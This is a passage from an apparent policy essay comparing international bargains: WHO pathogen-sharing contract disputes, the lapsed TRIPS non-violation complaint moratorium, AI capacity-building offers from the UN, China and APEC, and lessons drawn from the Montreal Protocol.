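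The main dispute is about contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group of developing countries asked in September for standard contracts stating what each manufacturer gives in return for pathogens. They want contracts because a treaty binds governments, not companies. If a company promised doses and then sold them elsewhere, the WHO could take it to arbitration only if the company had signed a contract. The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, objects to what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

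The African countries want regional centres to keep control of genetic sequence data and companies to accept binding terms before they see it, while the EU favours a mixture of approaches. The best argument for the EU's caution is speed. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine two days later, without a sample or a contract. If it had been delayed by negotiations over terms, more people would have died. But the example also shows why developing countries are worried, because a company that can make a vaccine from a published sequence has no reason to sign a contract that covers only samples.

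*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that the September round brought positions closer but did not reach consensus. In November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said there had been considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Even a finished annex would have a large gap, because the United States, home to several of the biggest vaccine makers, has left the WHO.

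### Complaints about rules that nobody broke

Developing countries lost one of the protections in TRIPS while they were seeking more from the agreement. A WTO member can usually complain about a measure that breaks no rule if the measure deprives it of a benefit that it could reasonably have expected from an agreement. The negotiators of TRIPS ruled out these "non-violation complaints" for five years and asked the TRIPS Council to examine what they could cover and how they would work. Ministers then renewed a promise not to bring them at successive conferences, but the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March 2026 without a renewal.

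Medicine prices are the usual example. Suppose a country grants a Swiss company a patent on a diabetes drug, respects the patent in full, and then caps the drug's price at $35 a month, down from $400. TRIPS does not forbid price controls, but Switzerland could still argue that the cap had taken away most of the profit its company expected from the patent. If Switzerland won, the other country would not have to abolish the cap, but the two would have to negotiate a satisfactory adjustment, such as a higher price or a concession on something else.

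The figures are from a Colombian statement reproduced in IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium*. Colombia's delegate told the WTO that "one economically advanced country" had made such a cut to the price of insulin, and called the cut wonderful. The country was evidently the United States, which capped insulin at $35 a month for older patients in 2023 and is the chief supporter of these complaints.

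The United States and Switzerland argue that Article 64.1 of TRIPS brought the WTO's ordinary dispute rules into the agreement, including those on non-violation complaints. Article 64.2 suspended these complaints for a time. The two countries say the complaints apply now that the suspension has run out, and that a panel of judges can work out the details in the first case. The American government told the WTO that members had been "deprived of an important tool" for enforcing their rights.

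The South Centre disagrees. It argues that Article 64.3 requires members to approve the scope and modalities by consensus before anyone can bring a complaint, which they have never done, and that the promise that lapsed in Yaoundé was only a political one not to bring complaints. It also argues that TRIPS sets minimum standards and does not open particular markets, so nobody can tell what benefit a country should have expected from it. Most WTO members agree, including rich ones such as Canada, Japan and the EU.

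The wording of Article 64.3 gives the American reading some support. It lets ministers extend the period of suspension by consensus, which suggests that the suspension ends if they don't. The South Centre's case is stronger on history, because members could not agree in the 1990s whether such complaints belonged in TRIPS, and Hungary was already arguing in 1999 that they would stay inadmissible without a decision. According to Kanth's anonymous sources, Brazil, China, Thailand and the least developed countries were among those that backed this position at a meeting in April 2026. The United States and Switzerland found little support.

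A complainant would have trouble winning even if a panel heard the case. In a 1998 dispute over photographic film, a WTO panel held that a country cannot claim to have expected a benefit if it could have foreseen the measure that took the benefit away. The IELP Blog points out that nearly every government controls medicine prices, so a new price cap should be foreseeable. A defendant that lost could also block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct appeals body, unless both sides had joined the substitute process for appeals, which the United States has not. The South Centre regards the lack of appeal judges as a danger because nobody could correct a bad ruling.

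The greater risk is probably pressure during trade negotiations. A negotiator could mention a possible complaint while asking a small country to lengthen its patents or relax its tests for granting them. The country might give way to avoid the legal cost, and there would be no ruling for anyone to examine. The United States has filed no WTO complaint of any kind since 2019, and its tariff deal with Malaysia shows how much it can ask for without filing one.

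A package deal is the most likely solution. Kanth reports that India and others might accept a four-year ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which American companies want, in return for four more years without non-violation complaints. The WTO's General Council met in October 2026 but took no concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Its members were busy with proposals to reform the organisation, and Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) describes complaints from smaller delegations that they could not keep up with the meetings. Poorer countries may struggle to get their issues onto such a full schedule.

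### Offers on AI, without a rule to trade for

Governments have made several offers to help developing countries with AI, but so far they have asked for no common rule in return. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and it met in Geneva in July 2026. It covers open-source models and the gap in AI skills and computing power between rich and poor countries, among other subjects, but not military AI. Its mandate is limited to discussion, so it cannot require anyone to provide help. Its chairs produce summaries that feed into a later review of UN digital policy. Separately, the UN Secretary-General has called for a fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, whereas each rich member of the Montreal Protocol must pay a share.

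China has come closer to offering a bargain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help developing countries build their capacity and to align rules and technical standards. China's draft rules promise easier exports to members, which would give them a real advantage over countries that stayed outside, much as ozone treaty members could trade in CFCs and others could not. But China's commerce ministry would decide what to license and could reverse its decisions, and members would have no procedure for holding it to the offer.

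All 21 members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum for economic cooperation, agreed on brief wording about open-source AI at a meeting in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that the members, including the United States and China, supported open-source models with "strong security assurance" and called for respect for security, data protection and intellectual property. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, said it was the first time that APEC ministers had agreed to cooperate on open source.

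APEC's statements do not bind its members, and much depends on who decides whether a model is secure enough. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase offers hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before using them. The House chairs who want Chinese models out of federal contracts could equally cite it to justify a ban. A developing country with no testing laboratory would have to rely on someone else's assessment, and Washington and Beijing would probably give it different answers.

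### What the working bargains share

The Montreal Protocol has worked, and the flu framework has worked between pandemics. In both cases, poorer countries could withhold something rich countries needed. India and China could have kept making CFCs, and Indonesia did stop sending viruses. Developing countries had already signed TRIPS when they asked for more technology under it, so they had little left to offer in return. They were in the same position when they had to request the vaccine decision from the governments whose companies owned the patents. This also explains the argument over the Pandemic Agreement, since a country that shares a virus before discussing vaccines loses its strongest means of bargaining for them.

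Payment worked best when it followed a formula and funded a specific task. Under the Multilateral Fund, an Indian foam maker could apply for the cost of a machine, and donors could check that it had stopped using the old chemical. By contrast, Article 66.2 of TRIPS doesn't require any government to spend a particular sum, and a training workshop counts as much as a factory. Joint control of the Fund probably also helped, although it didn't stop donors from refusing to finance research on HFC-134a.

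The common rule was also easy to check. An official can count tonnes of a chemical, and a station on a Korean island can detect cheating in China. There is no similar measure for a rule that companies must assess the risks of their AI. A bargain over AI might have to begin with something governments can count, such as large data centres.

Neither bargain forced a company to teach a competitor its process. The ozone treaty brought money and cheap substitutes, and the flu framework brought promises of doses. Indian producers learned to make HFC-134a by paying for their own research. So a Kenyan battery maker could reasonably hope that a treaty on this model would pay for its equipment, its engineers' training and perhaps a licence. It would still have to find a company willing to sell it the drying schedule, and governments could help most by making sure there were several sellers.

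Rich countries may feel that they don't yet need much from poorer ones on AI, because few poorer countries could train a dangerous model. But anyone can copy an open-weight model and, with a few good computers, misuse it from any country. If that became a serious danger, rich governments would have the same reason to pay for other countries' cooperation as they had when India and China were planning to make more CFCs.
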